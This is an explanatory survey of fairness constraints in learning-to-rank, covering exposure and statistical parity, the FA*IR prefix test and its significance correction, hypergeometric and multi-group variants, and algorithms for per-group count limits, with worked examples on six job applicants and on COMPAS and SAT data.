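# Fairness constraints in learning-to-rank: statistical parity, exposure, re-ranking and fair training

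## Ranking, exposure and statistical parity

Learning-to-rank uses machine learning to order items, such as web pages for a search query, products for a shopper, or applicants for a vacancy. A fairness constraint is a rule about how the system divides places in its lists, or the attention those places receive, among the people and organisations behind the items. Most of these rules are meant to protect a group defined by an attribute such as sex or race, known as a protected group.

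Fairness research in machine learning developed around yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and its definitions only partly apply to rankings. A bank can in principle approve every good borrower, but only one item can be first in a ranking. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) add in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that rankings repeat. An applicant who ranks low in one employer's list can rank high in the next, so a ranking system has opportunities a lender lacks to make up for a low position.

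### How a ranking system learns

Each training example pairs a query with an item and describes the pair by numerical features, such as how often the query's words occur in a page or how many years of experience an applicant has. The example also has a relevance label, which grades how well the item answers the query. Human assessors can supply the grades, or engineers can infer them from clicks and purchases. Hand grading is slow. In the search-engine data used in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), every query-document pair has 90 features, and assessors graded documents for 360 queries on a five-level scale, while the click logs cover 130,788 different queries.

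A training algorithm uses the examples to fit a scoring function, which maps features to a single number. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes the simplest version, which minimises the error between each item's predicted score and its label. Pairwise versions take one relevant and one irrelevant item and adjust the function so that the relevant one scores higher. In these versions, only the order of the scores matters. When a new query arrives, the system scores every candidate and sorts them by score.

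Zehlike and colleagues also give a toy example of how this fails. A random draw picks six of eight college applicants for training, and in that sample all the men happen to rank above all the women. A model fitted to the sample is likely to treat sex as a strong predictor. It may then rank a man with a true grade of 6 above a woman with a true grade of 8.

Clicks bring in a distortion of their own. Users look at high positions far more than at low ones, a tendency called position bias. The usual model, which *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) sets out, multiplies two probabilities:

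P(click) = P(item is relevant) × P(user examines that position)

An item near the bottom therefore collects few clicks however good it is, and a system that treated clicks as a direct measure of quality would keep it there. Engineers can correct for this if they know how likely users are to examine each position. The common advice for estimating these probabilities is to swap items at random for real users and measure how clicks change, but companies limit such experiments and plan them months ahead. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) adds a cut-off to the model, setting the probability of examination to zero below the last position shown. Examination also varies between users. *Addressing Personalized Bias* grouped users by browsing habit and found that some look mainly at the first result while others read well down the page.

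### Why systems sort by relevance

The Probability Ranking Principle is the justification for sorting documents by relevance. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* states the principle that a system is as effective for the user as its data permit if it ranks documents by decreasing probability of relevance and estimates those probabilities as accurately as the data allow.

Ordering items by relevance maximizes the value of a list, defined as the sum over all positions of the item's relevance times a position weight that decreases down the list. If the less relevant of two adjacent items is on top, swapping them raises the value by the difference in their relevance times the difference in their position weights. Any list that is not in order of relevance contains such a pair, so it can be improved.

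The argument for the probability ranking principle assumes that each item's value doesn't depend on the other items. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle can fail without this assumption. For example, two near-identical news stories are not worth twice as much as one. The principle is also based only on value to the searcher, which was reasonable when the items were library books.

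The standard measure of that value is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. In its usual modern form, an item at position j contributes its relevance divided by log₂(1 + j):

DCG = Σ relevance(j) / log₂(1 + j)

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, divided each document's relevance grade by the logarithm of its rank and left the first position undiscounted. They wanted a gentler discount than division by rank, to allow for persistent users. Under their formula, a document at position 1,024 still counts for a tenth of its grade. The logarithm is a convention, and *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes that it had no sound theoretical justification beyond being a smooth decay.

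Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides a list's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. This puts easy and hard queries on one scale, but *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) proves that averages of NDCG can order systems differently from averages of DCG. Suppose two queries have best possible DCGs of 10 and 1. System A scores 9 and 0.5, and system B scores 8 and 0.9. A has the higher total DCG (9.5 against 8.9) but the lower average NDCG (0.70 against 0.85). Papers on fair ranking mostly report how far a constraint lowers one of these two measures, and the choice of measure can change which system ranks higher.

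### Six applicants

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a small example to show how sorting affects the people being ranked. Employers search a job site for a software engineer, and six applicants match. The applicants have nearly equal relevance, defined as the share of employers making that search who would find the applicant suitable.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Position weight, 1/log₂(1 + j) |
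| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man 1 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Man 2 | 0.81 | 0.631 |
| 3 | Man 3 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Woman 1 | 0.79 | 0.431 |
| 5 | Woman 2 | 0.78 | 0.387 |
| 6 | Woman 3 | 0.77 | 0.356 |

Exposure is the attention an item can expect. In a fixed list, it is the weight of the item's position. Some systems use a randomised ranking, drawing an order from a probability distribution each time they show the list. Exposure is then the average of the position weights, weighted by the item's chance of landing in each position. In the table, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less, although the two groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03.

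(Singh and Joachims write "30% less", which matches the absolute difference of 0.32 and not the relative one. Their relevance figures also shift by a hundredth or two from page to page. Those in the table reproduce the DCG they print, 3.8193, which uses natural logarithms. In base 2 the same list has a DCG of 2.647, and the change of base rescales everything equally.)

The order has little effect on utility to employers. Ranking all three women first would reverse the exposure gap and lower DCG by about 1%, from 2.647 to 2.619 (an NDCG of 0.989). The size of the gap depends on the assumed attention weights. If attention fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the women would get 66% less exposure than the men instead of 45%.

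This is why *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on recruitment software, follows Singh and Joachims in measuring exposure rather than selection. Recruiters focus on the top of a shortlist whether or not they hire from it. Even a perfect NDCG, like that of the sorted list above, does not rule out unequal exposure.

### Counts, equal exposure and merit

In classification, statistical parity (also called demographic parity) means that every group has the same chance of a favourable decision. The simplest way to apply this to rankings is to count the positions each group gets. A list has proportional counts if each group's share of the positions matches a target, such as its share of all candidates. Counting only over the whole top ten would allow a system to fill positions six to ten with one group, so many methods count in every prefix, meaning the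 first k positions for each k.

Zehlike and colleagues give an example in which four men and four women apply to a university that interviews the top four. The four highest scorers are three men and one woman, with a total score of 47. Replacing the fourth-placed man with the next woman gives two of each and a total of 45. To get the balance right in every prefix of the ranking as well, the university also has to move the other woman from third place to second. The target share can be an even split, or it can match the make-up of all candidates, of candidates with at least some relevance, or of society at large. Ekstrand and colleagues list these options and find no consensus among researchers on which to use.

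Equal exposure applies parity to attention by requiring each group to have the same average exposure. Proportional counts don't guarantee this. If the six applicants alternate by gender, starting with a man, the counts in every prefix are as even as possible, but the women's average exposure is 0.47, a quarter less than the men's 0.63.

Merit-based exposure is a rule that gives groups or single items exposure in proportion to their relevance. The men average 0.81 in relevance and the women 0.78, so the men should get about 4% more exposure, but sorting by relevance gives them 82% more. Singh and Joachims call the rule a disparate treatment constraint, which can be confusing because in US law disparate treatment means treating groups differently on purpose.

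The six positions have a total of 3.305 units of attention in any order. Equal exposure therefore gives each group an average of 0.551, while merit-based exposure gives the men 0.561 and the women 0.540. The two goals nearly coincide when the groups' relevance is this close, and linear programming can find a randomised ranking that meets either.

### Groups and individuals

A rule about group averages can leave large gaps in exposure within a group. In the sorted list, the first man has twice the exposure of the third (1.000 against 0.500), although they have nearly the same relevance (0.82 and 0.80). Individual fairness calls for similar treatment of similar people, which for rankings means similar exposure for similar relevance. Singh and Joachims found the same steep drop in exposure among the men even after imposing merit-based exposure on the two groups. In the extreme, their remedy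 is to treat each applicant as a separate group.

A single fixed ranking can't fully satisfy individual fairness, because two equally good applicants can't both be ranked first. Full individual fairness requires either a randomised ranking or many rankings over which exposure evens out.

Group and individual fairness can also conflict. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) describes group fairness as a commitment to treating groups fairly even if people with similar qualifications get different outcomes as a result. In the university case, a man with a score of 10 loses his interview to a woman with a score of 8.

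### Setting relevance aside

Proportional counts and equal exposure set each group's share without regard to relevance. Whether that is defensible depends largely on how much one trusts the scores. Ekstrand and colleagues connect statistical parity with an assumption called "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not differ in what matters for the task, so any difference in their scores comes from biased measurement or past discrimination. The opposing assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the scores are sound, and merit-based exposure needs something like it. Data can't settle which assumption is right, because nobody observes true ability directly.

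Zehlike and colleagues cite a report on the 2015 results of the SAT, a US college admissions test, in which white test-takers averaged 534 in mathematics and Black test-takers 428. Many attribute the gap to racial and class inequalities early in life. Scores may also overstate the potential of students who can pay for preparation. Ranking students by raw score carries both effects into the ranking.

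The same doubt applies to the six applicants. Singh and Joachims remark in a footnote that the men's tiny advantage might come from 3% of employers being biased against women. If so, merit-based exposure would carry that bias into the ranking, though much less strongly than sorting does.

A legal quota or an institution's own policy is another reason to set relevance aside. If a university must interview women in proportion to their applications, the rule fixes women's share of the interviews, and relevance determines only who is interviewed within each group.

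Equal exposure reduces ranking quality much more when relevance really does differ. Singh and Joachims lower the women's relevance to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The constraint produces the same ranking as before, because it does not depend on relevance, and roughly every second place goes to someone almost no employer wants. The men's total exposure falls from 2.13 to 1.65, and DCG drops by about a fifth, compared with less than half a percent for the near-equal applicants. The women gain little, because employers who see them will rarely be interested.

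### Before, during or after training

Designers can intervene in a ranking system at three points, and each requires different information. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by relabelling or reweighting examples. It requires knowing each person's group and having some idea of what unbiased data would look like. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) warns that an unbiased training set is hard to build and that trying to build one can lead to reverse discrimination.

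In-processing builds the fairness goal into the ranker's training, often as a penalty for unfair orderings. It needs group labels during training, but the finished model can score new applicants without them if group membership is not one of its features. According to Zehlike and colleagues, the drawback is that it does not guarantee fairness for lists outside the training data.

Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and re-ranks each list after scoring. It can guarantee a group its share of every list, but to do so it needs every candidate's group at query time, and acting on group membership this late in the decision may invite a legal challenge. It is also limited to the candidates and scores that the model supplies, as *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) points out. Large systems usually run a quick first search to narrow the pool before the main ranking, and if that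 search drops most of the women, re-ranking cannot restore them.

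## FA*IR: a test for under-representation at every depth of the list

A rule about group counts in every prefix needs some tolerance, because three places can't be split evenly between two groups and even an unbiased process will sometimes rank three men first. FA\*IR is a post-processing method that uses a statistical test to decide how large a shortfall of protected candidates to tolerate. It re-ranks a list only if some prefix has fewer of them than chance would plausibly produce.

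### Rankings by coin toss

FA*IR takes its random model of ranking from *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016). The procedure splits an existing ranking into protected and other candidates, keeping each group in its original order. For each place, it independently chooses the protected group with probability p and the other group otherwise, then takes the best remaining candidate from that group. Once one group runs out, the other fills the remaining places. If women are the protected group, p = 0 puts every man above every woman, and p = 0.5 mixes the two evenly.

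Yang and Stoyanovich used such lists to try out three measures of statistical parity. The simplest, called rND, compares the protected group's share of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with its share of all N candidates:

rND = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log₂ i) × |protected share of top i − protected share of all|, for i = 10, 20, …, N

Z is the largest value the sum can take, so 0 means parity and 1 is the worst case. The logarithm gives a gap in the top 10 more weight than the same gap in the top 100. A second measure, rKL, replaces the difference in shares with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is smoother and works for more than two groups. The third, rRD, compares ratios of protected to other candidates and is only meaningful when the protected group is a minority.

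The measures can score the same list quite differently. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by number of prior arrests, with Black defendants as the protected group, rND was 0.23 and rKL only 0.04. Neither measure has a threshold for calling a list unfair. The first cut-off is at ten, so the order within the top ten also has no effect on the measures. For a list of five men and five women, the sum is zero whether the men come first or the two groups alternate.

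### The condition on every prefix

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, turned the coin-toss model into a test of every prefix. If the first k places contain x protected candidates, the probability that coin tosses would produce x or fewer is

F(x; k, p) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j = 0 to x

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. The prefix passes if F(x; k, p) is greater than a significance level α, which the experiments set at 0.1. The ranking passes if every prefix does. As *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) explains, the test is one-tailed: the alternative hypothesis is that the true probability is below p. A list with too many protected candidates therefore never fails.

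Take p = 0.5. Coin tosses put three men on top with probability 0.125, so such a list passes. Four men on top have probability 0.0625, which is below 0.1, so at least one of the first four places must go to a woman. The same calculation gives the minimum for every prefix:

| First k places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
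| Minimum number of women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In Singh and Joachims's example, six software engineers are sorted by relevance, and all three men come first. This list passes the test because the number of women in the top 1 through top 6 positions is 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, which never falls below the minimum. FA\*IR would therefore leave the list unchanged, even though the women get 45% less exposure on average than the men.

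A longer list can be more lopsided and still pass. If women take only places 4, 7 and 9 of the first ten, the ranking meets every minimum, but women receive 23% of the total exposure under the usual logarithmic weights. The test rejects only shortfalls that are unlikely to arise by chance, and even large shortfalls are fairly likely in short prefixes, which cover the places that get the most attention.

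### Correcting for many tests

FA*IR tests every prefix, so a list that is fair by the coin-toss definition has several chances to fail, and the overall failure rate can exceed α. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, 6.25% of coin-toss lists fail at place four because they have no woman in the first four places. Another 3.1% first fall short at place seven, and another 3.5% at place nine. In total, 12.9% of fair lists fail within ten places, compared with the intended 10%. The figure is 14.6% for twelve places and keeps growing with length.

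Zehlike and colleagues correct for this with the AdjustSignificance procedure. For a trial significance level, it computes the table of minimum counts and splits the list into blocks that end wherever the minimum rises, as at places four, seven and nine above. It then moves from block to block, tracking the probability of each protected count and discarding lists that fall below the minimum. The total probability left at the end is the chance that a fair list passes. A binary search over trial levels finds α_c, the level at which fair lists fail 10% of the time overall. Each trial level takes on the order of k² steps. The calculation depends on k and p but not on the candidates, so engineers need to do it only once.

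For p = 0.5, α_c is 0.0207 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. The Šidák correction, which assumes independent tests, would give about 0.001 for a list of 100. That value would make the test far too lenient because the prefixes overlap, so a list that passes at place 50 will probably pass at place 51.

The correction weakens the test at the top of the list. At a significance level of 0.0207, the minimum counts of women for the first ten places fall to 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. A list of 100 may therefore open with five men, while an uncorrected test allows three. At place 100, the minimum falls from 44 women to 40. Protection in the first few places weakens as the list being checked gets longer, even if most users stop reading after those places.

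Short lists caused a different problem, because minimum counts are whole numbers and the failure rate therefore moves in jumps. For ten places and p = 0.5, one table rejects 7.5% of fair lists and the next stricter one rejects 11.1%, and no table falls in between. For lists of 40, the original procedure found no suitable significance level when p was 0.4 or less. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) fixes this by searching the possible tables for the one whose failure rate is closest to the target.

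### Building the list

FA\*IR puts the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, each with the highest score first. It then fills the list from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at the current position, the algorithm takes the first candidate in the protected queue. Otherwise it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues.

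The six engineers show how this works at p = 0.6, where the uncorrected minimum counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2:

1. Places one and two have no requirement, so they go to Man 1 (0.82) and Man 2 (0.81).
2. Place three requires a woman, so Woman 1 (0.79) overtakes Man 3 (0.80).
3. At place four one woman is still enough, and Man 3 has the highest remaining score.
4. Place five requires a second woman, Woman 2, which leaves place six to Woman 3.

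Average exposure is now 0.69 for the men and 0.41 for the women, compared with 0.71 and 0.39 before. To make the two groups alternate, a user would have to set p to 0.7, although women are only half of the applicants.

Zehlike and colleagues prove that FA\*IR's ranking is optimal under a measure of loss to individual candidates. A candidate loses out if someone with a lower score ranks above them, and the loss is the gap between the candidate's score and the lowest score ranked above them. *Selection utility* depends on the largest loss among people left off the list, and *ordering utility* on the largest loss among people on it. Of all the rankings that pass the test and keep each group in score order, FA\*IR's has the best possible selection utility, and the best ordering utility among those that tie on selection utility.

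The proof uses the fact that, if each group stays in score order, the number of protected candidates on the list determines who is on it. FA\*IR admits a lower-scoring protected candidate only when the table requires one, so it never displaces more people than necessary. The guarantee requires at least k candidates in each group. If the protected group runs out, the lower part of the list may fail the test.

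Building a list of k people from n candidates takes on the order of n + k log k steps, which cover one pass through the candidates and keeping two queues of at most k people in order. This is fast enough to do at query time.

### What the re-ranking cost

Zehlike and colleagues compared FA\*IR with a group-blind ranking and with a method that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. Feldman's method changes the scores before the usual sorting. For example, a woman at the 80th percentile among women receives the score of a man at the 80th percentile among men.

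The candidates came from four sources of data. One was COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that several US jurisdictions use to predict reoffending. The task there was to list the 1,000 people least likely to reoffend, who might be considered for a pardon. The other three sources were 1,000 German credit applicants, 1.6 million SAT scores generated from the published 2014 distribution, and 40 profiles for each of three searches on the job site XING. The table gives seven of the ten comparisons. Its last column shows how many places the listed candidate with the largest ordering loss dropped.

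| Data and protected group | p | Protected share: group-blind / FA\*IR / Feldman | NDCG: FA\*IR / Feldman | Places lost: FA\*IR / Feldman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, African American | 0.5 | 25% / 46% / 51% | 0.9858 / 0.9779 | 319 / 393 |
| COMPAS, women | 0.2 | 28% / 28% / 19% | 0.9999 / 0.9972 | 1 / 278 |
| Credit, under 25 | 0.2 | 9% / 15% / 15% | 0.9983 / 0.9952 | 7 / 8 |
| Credit, under 35 | 0.6 | 24% / 50% / 55% | 0.9913 / 0.9853 | 30 / 36 |
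| SAT, women | 0.6 | 49% / 57% / 56% | 0.9996 / 0.9996 | 365 / 241 |
| XING economists, women | 0.3 | 28% / 28% / 28% | 1.0000 / 0.9935 | 0 / 5 |
| XING market analysts, men | 0.4 | 43% / 43% / 43% | 1.0000 / 0.9422 | 0 / 5 |

FA\*IR usually has the higher NDCG, partly because it changes the ranking less. On COMPAS by race, it stops at 46% protected candidates, because the corrected test for 1,000 places and p = 0.5 requires only 463. Feldman's method goes to 51%, the group's share of the data. The two XING rows where FA\*IR changes nothing are a fairer illustration of its strength, because those lists already passed the test. On COMPAS by gender, women were 19% of the data but already had 28% of the places. Because FA\*IR's test is one-sided, it left their share unchanged, while Feldman's method reduced it.

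Some people lose a lot in the re-ranking even though NDCG is still 0.9858. Raising the African American share from 25% to 46% of 1,000 places pushes about 210 other people off the list. Among those who stay on it, the person with the largest ordering loss falls 319 places and ends up below someone whose score is lower by a fifth of the whole scale.

These losses barely show in NDCG because it sums scores weighted by position, regardless of whose they are. When one person falls and another with a similar score takes the place, the sum barely changes. The position weights are also nearly flat far down the list. A fall from place 400 to place 719 lowers a candidate's weight from 0.116 to 0.105. The weights of all 1,000 places add up to 123, so even for a candidate with a perfect score, the change is about 0.01% of that total.

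Zehlike and colleagues attribute the small losses in utility to the top positions, which dominate utility and change little. This explanation works better for short lists than for this one, where the first hundred places carry only 17% of the total weight. Their measures of individual loss are more informative here. The number of places lost also has to be read alongside the score gap. In the SAT data, a student falls 365 places, but the gap is under 2% of the scale because so many students have nearly the same score.

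All of these figures are calculated as if the scores were accurate. If COMPAS scores are biased against African Americans, as critics have argued, some of the measured loss comes from removing an unearned advantage.

### Sampling from a finite pool

The coin-toss model keeps p constant however many protected candidates have already appeared, as if each selected candidate went back into the pool. In a real shortlist, no candidate can appear twice, which makes extreme results less likely. *hyperFA\*IR* therefore replaces the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If 3 of 10 applicants are protected and the first two places have gone to one protected and one other applicant, the chance that the next applicant is protected is 2 in 8 rather than 3 in 10. The two distributions start to differ noticeably once the list includes more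 than about a tenth of the pool.

The six engineers, three men and three women, can appear in 20 different gender patterns, all equally likely if gender plays no part in the order. Only one pattern puts all three men on top, so its probability is 5%. The hypergeometric test rejects this list at α = 0.1, even after correction for testing every prefix. The binomial test gives three men on top a probability of 12.5% and passes the list.

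*hyperFA\*IR* makes the correction by simulation. It shuffles the group labels many times, finds the most extreme prefix in each shuffled list, and counts how often that prefix is as extreme as the one in the real list. In a cohort of 56 university students ranked by grades, 58% came from poorer families, but they were under-represented almost everywhere except the very top. A shortfall that extreme appeared in 4.1% of shuffles. The binomial model also flagged this list, but as a milder case.

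A two-sided version of the test also catches problems at the bottom of the list. In another cohort, women were over-represented for most of the list, so only men were left for the last places. The hypergeometric test gave this ranking a score of 1.7% and rejected it, but the binomial test did not reject it.

### Who chooses p

FA\*IR does not show whether a low count reflects discrimination. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to have already decided that the original ranking rests on inappropriate grounds, and to take p from a law or a voluntary commitment. Their examples are a US goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of the workforce in federal agencies, and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. FA\*IR computes the table of minimum counts from p and α, whereas some other methods require the user to supply the counts.

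The choice of p can determine whether a list passes. In January 2017, XING's first ten results for "economist" were one woman followed by nine men. At p = 0.3 this list passes, since one woman in the top ten is enough. At p = 0.4 it fails, because the first nine places must include two women. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (*FairSearch*, 2019) released FA\*IR as a plug-in for the search engine Elasticsearch, where p and α are settings in the query, so an engineer can change whether the same list passes by changing p.

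A target p is also much weaker than a quota of the same size. With p = 0.12, as in the US disability goal, an uncorrected test at α = 0.1 passes a list with nobody from the protected group in the first 18 places. An employer who reads only the first page of results might therefore never see a disabled applicant. The test protects small minorities least at the top of the list, where readers pay the most attention. Users can partly compensate by raising p or α, but then the number they set no longer matches the legal or moral target it came from.

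The test can also be used to audit a ranking without changing its order. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) includes it in a summary for readers of a ranking, along with two other statistical tests of parity.

### Several protected groups

The original FA\*IR handles one protected group. Running it for each group in turn fails when two groups are due the same place, because the method has no rule for choosing between them. Merging the groups into one lets the higher-scoring group take all the reserved places.

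*Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group. The test computes the probability that the die gives every protected group at most the number of places it actually has, and this probability must again exceed α. Users can define groups by combinations of attributes, such as young women of colour, to guard against discrimination specific to that combination.

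With several groups, there is no longer a single table of minimum counts. Suppose two protected groups each have a target of one third and α is 0.1, without correction. Anyone can take the first two places, but the third must go to a member of either protected group. If group A gets it, the fourth place must go to either a second member of group A, which gives a probability of 0.14, or a first member of group B, which gives 0.26. The algorithm stores such alternatives in a tree and follows the more probable branch, here the one with a member of each group.

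The method could instead choose whichever candidate has the higher score, but Zehlike and colleagues reject this on principle. They intervene because the scores may be biased against each group to a different degree, so comparing scores across groups would favour the protected group with the least biased scores. Without this comparison, the method loses its guarantee of optimal utility. The tree can also grow exponentially with the length of the list, and the significance correction relies on 10,000 simulated rankings for each trial level. Engineers can store the finished tree and reuse it as long as the targets stay the same.

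In one experiment, Zehlike and colleagues ranked 500 people by COMPAS scores and protected two age groups, those under 25 and those from 25 to 45, with a target of one third each. The group-blind list contained nobody under 25. The original FA\*IR, which treated the two groups as one, still included nobody under 25, and all of the gain went to the 25-to-45 group. The new version brought people under 25 onto the list, partly by reducing the 25-to-45 group's exposure to below its group-blind level. NDCG fell by 0.058 with the new version and by 0.0004 with the original.

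The loss was larger still in a list of 300 with a target of 25% for each of three groups: young women of colour, young white women and young men of colour. Together these groups made up 17% of the pool, but the targets reserved about three quarters of the places for them, and NDCG fell by 0.18. When the targets matched each group's share of the pool, NDCG fell by 0.018.

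## Upper and lower limits on how many items of each group appear

FA\*IR computes its minimum counts from a target share and a significance level, and it sets no maximum. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) lets the user set both a lower and an upper limit on each group's count in every prefix. An algorithm then looks for the most valuable list within those limits. An item can belong to several groups at once, which makes the problem much harder.

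### Matching items to positions

Suppose m items compete for n positions, and W(i, j) is the value of putting item i at position j. For DCG, this is the item's relevance times the position weight. Let x(i, j) be 1 if item i goes to position j and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise

Σ W(i, j) × x(i, j), over all items i and positions j

while keeping, for every group g and every prefix length k,

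L(k, g) ≤ Σ x(i, j) ≤ U(k, g), over items i in group g and positions j from 1 to k

The sum in the second formula is the number of items from group g in the first k positions. Each position holds exactly one item, and each item fills at most one position.

Without the limits, finding the best ranking is a standard matching problem. A line connects every item to every position, labelled with the value of placing that item there. A ranking is a set of n lines that share no endpoints, and the best ranking has the highest total value. The Hungarian algorithm finds it for any set of values, and for DCG, sorting by relevance is enough. The limits rule out some matchings, often including the sorted list.

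Proportional limits need rounding. For a 50% share of three places, *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) allows one or two items from the group. The limits should also be cumulative, according to the paper, because if they applied separately to each short stretch of the list, rounding would make them so loose that a group could be missing from the whole upper part.

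### A cap of half for the six engineers

For the six software engineers, if neither gender may take more than half of any prefix, rounded up, the caps for prefixes of one to six places are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Each successive pair of places must then go to one man and one woman. DCG is higher when the more relevant person in a pair comes first, and here that is always the man, so the best list alternates between men and women, starting with Man 1 and Woman 1.

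DCG falls by about 0.2%, from 2.647 to 2.643. The women still get 25% less exposure than the men, compared with 45% less in the sorted list. Most of the remaining gap comes from first place, which gets 30% of the attention. Putting the woman first in the second and third pairs would reduce the gap to 15%, the smallest that any single list can reach under this cap.

Celis and colleagues, who had images and web pages in mind, warn that ranking people may need more thought, because two people with the same score can have different chances of a high place. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures the harm to individuals by dividing a person's new position by their original one. Man 3 drops from third to fifth, a factor of 1.7. Tighter caps can make the factor much larger. If one group has all the highest scores and may take only a fifth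 of each block of places, someone in it must fall to at least five times their original position.

Count limits also don't stop small differences in relevance from deciding the order within a group. Man 1 ranks above Man 2 in every search, although their relevance differs by 0.01. In *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023) draw the list at random from lists that all meet the group limits. Each engineer could have a one-in-three chance of appearing in the top two, while every list still has one man and one woman there. In their experiments, the method lost at most 6% of utility compared with earlier methods, including that of Celis and colleagues.

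### Groups that do not overlap

If each item belongs to one group and there are only upper limits, a greedy algorithm finds the best list. It fills the positions from the top, each time taking the most relevant remaining item that breaks no limit. For the six engineers, it takes Man 1, skips Man 2 because the limit on men is still one, and takes Woman 1.

The greedy list is optimal because repeated swaps can turn any best list into it without losing value. At the first place where the two lists differ, the best list has the greedy choice lower down or leaves it out, so swapping it into that place cannot reduce the value. The swap also respects the caps because members of a group appear in order of relevance, so the best list has no other item from that group in between.

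The greedy algorithm can fail when there are lower limits. Suppose the first three places must include someone from group B and someone from group C, but the highest scorers are all from group A. The algorithm gives the first two places to group A, which leaves one place for the two people required from groups B and C.

Celis and colleagues handle lower limits by turning the ranking into a network flow problem. Each group has a chain of links running from the bottom of the list to the top. Each chosen item adds one unit of flow, which enters at the bottom and leaves at the item's position. The flow that reaches position k is therefore the number of the group's items in the first k places. The capacity of the link there is the upper limit, and a large reward for the first few units through it enforces the lower limit. For n places and m candidates, the method takes on the order of n² × m steps,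 ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 10 places and 10,000 candidates, that is about a million steps, compared with about 10,000 for the greedy algorithm.

In *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, Ando and Yokoi (2026) proved that a greedy algorithm with an extra check can handle lower limits too. For each prefix that has limits, it goes down the sorted list and accepts an item only if the accepted items can still be completed to a valid set. In the example above, it takes one item from group A and then skips ahead to B and C. The limits at successive prefixes must be compatible, which they are if the same percentages apply at every tenth place.

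Ando and Yokoi's algorithm finds the valid list that reverses the fewest pairs of the original order. Their proof also implies that no other valid list has a higher DCG. Any other valid list can be reached from theirs by a series of swaps, each of which puts a less relevant item above a more relevant one and so never raises DCG. The algorithm also works for nested groups, such as countries within continents.

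### Groups that cross

Sex and race are harder to handle together because their groups overlap without one containing the other. Celis and colleagues measure this overlap with Δ (delta), the largest number of attributes that any one item has. If each person has a recorded sex, race and age group, Δ is 3.

If there are few combinations of attributes, dynamic programming still finds the best list. Items with the same combination appear in order of relevance, so the algorithm only has to track how many items of each combination it has used. It builds a table of the best value for every set of counts, starting from the empty list. With two sexes and three races, there are six combinations, and the table has up to 8,008 entries for a list of 10 items but up to 1.7 billion for a list of 100.

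For Δ of 3 or more, even deciding whether any valid list exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof translates a known hard problem into a ranking problem. Suppose a school has a list of possible lessons, each with a teacher, a room and a time, and wants to choose n of them so that each teacher, room and time is used at most once. If each lesson is an item with three attributes, and each attribute may appear at most once in the ranking, then a valid ranking of n items exists exactly when the school can choose n such lessons.

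The problem remains hard in general even if small violations are allowed. For any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases with a valid list from cases where every list exceeds some limit by more than a factor of c. Celis and colleagues left open whether the problem is already hard at Δ = 2.

These are worst-case results, and their proofs use a number of attributes that grows with the size of the problem. The problem is much easier for a recruiter who sets limits only for sex and a few ethnic groups.

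### What the approximation guarantees

For upper limits only, Celis and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose list has at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value, where Δ is the largest number of attributes any item has, and exceeds each limit by at most a factor of two. The algorithm considers item-position pairs from most to least valuable and accepts each pair that breaks no limit. Each accepted pair rules out at most Δ + 2 pairs from the best solution: one with the same position, one with the same item, and one for each of the item's attributes. None of those pairs is worth more than the accepted one, which gives the bound on value.

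A second pass fills any positions that are still empty. The items it adds meet the limits when counted separately, so the two passes together place at most twice the permitted number from any group.

For every position k, the second pass needs at least n items whose attributes all have an upper limit that rises between k − 1 and k. Celis and colleagues expect this to hold in practice because web pages far outnumber positions on a results page. But the cap of half for the six engineers fails the condition at every even position, because neither gender's limit rises there, and adding more applicants would not help. Valid lists still exist, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

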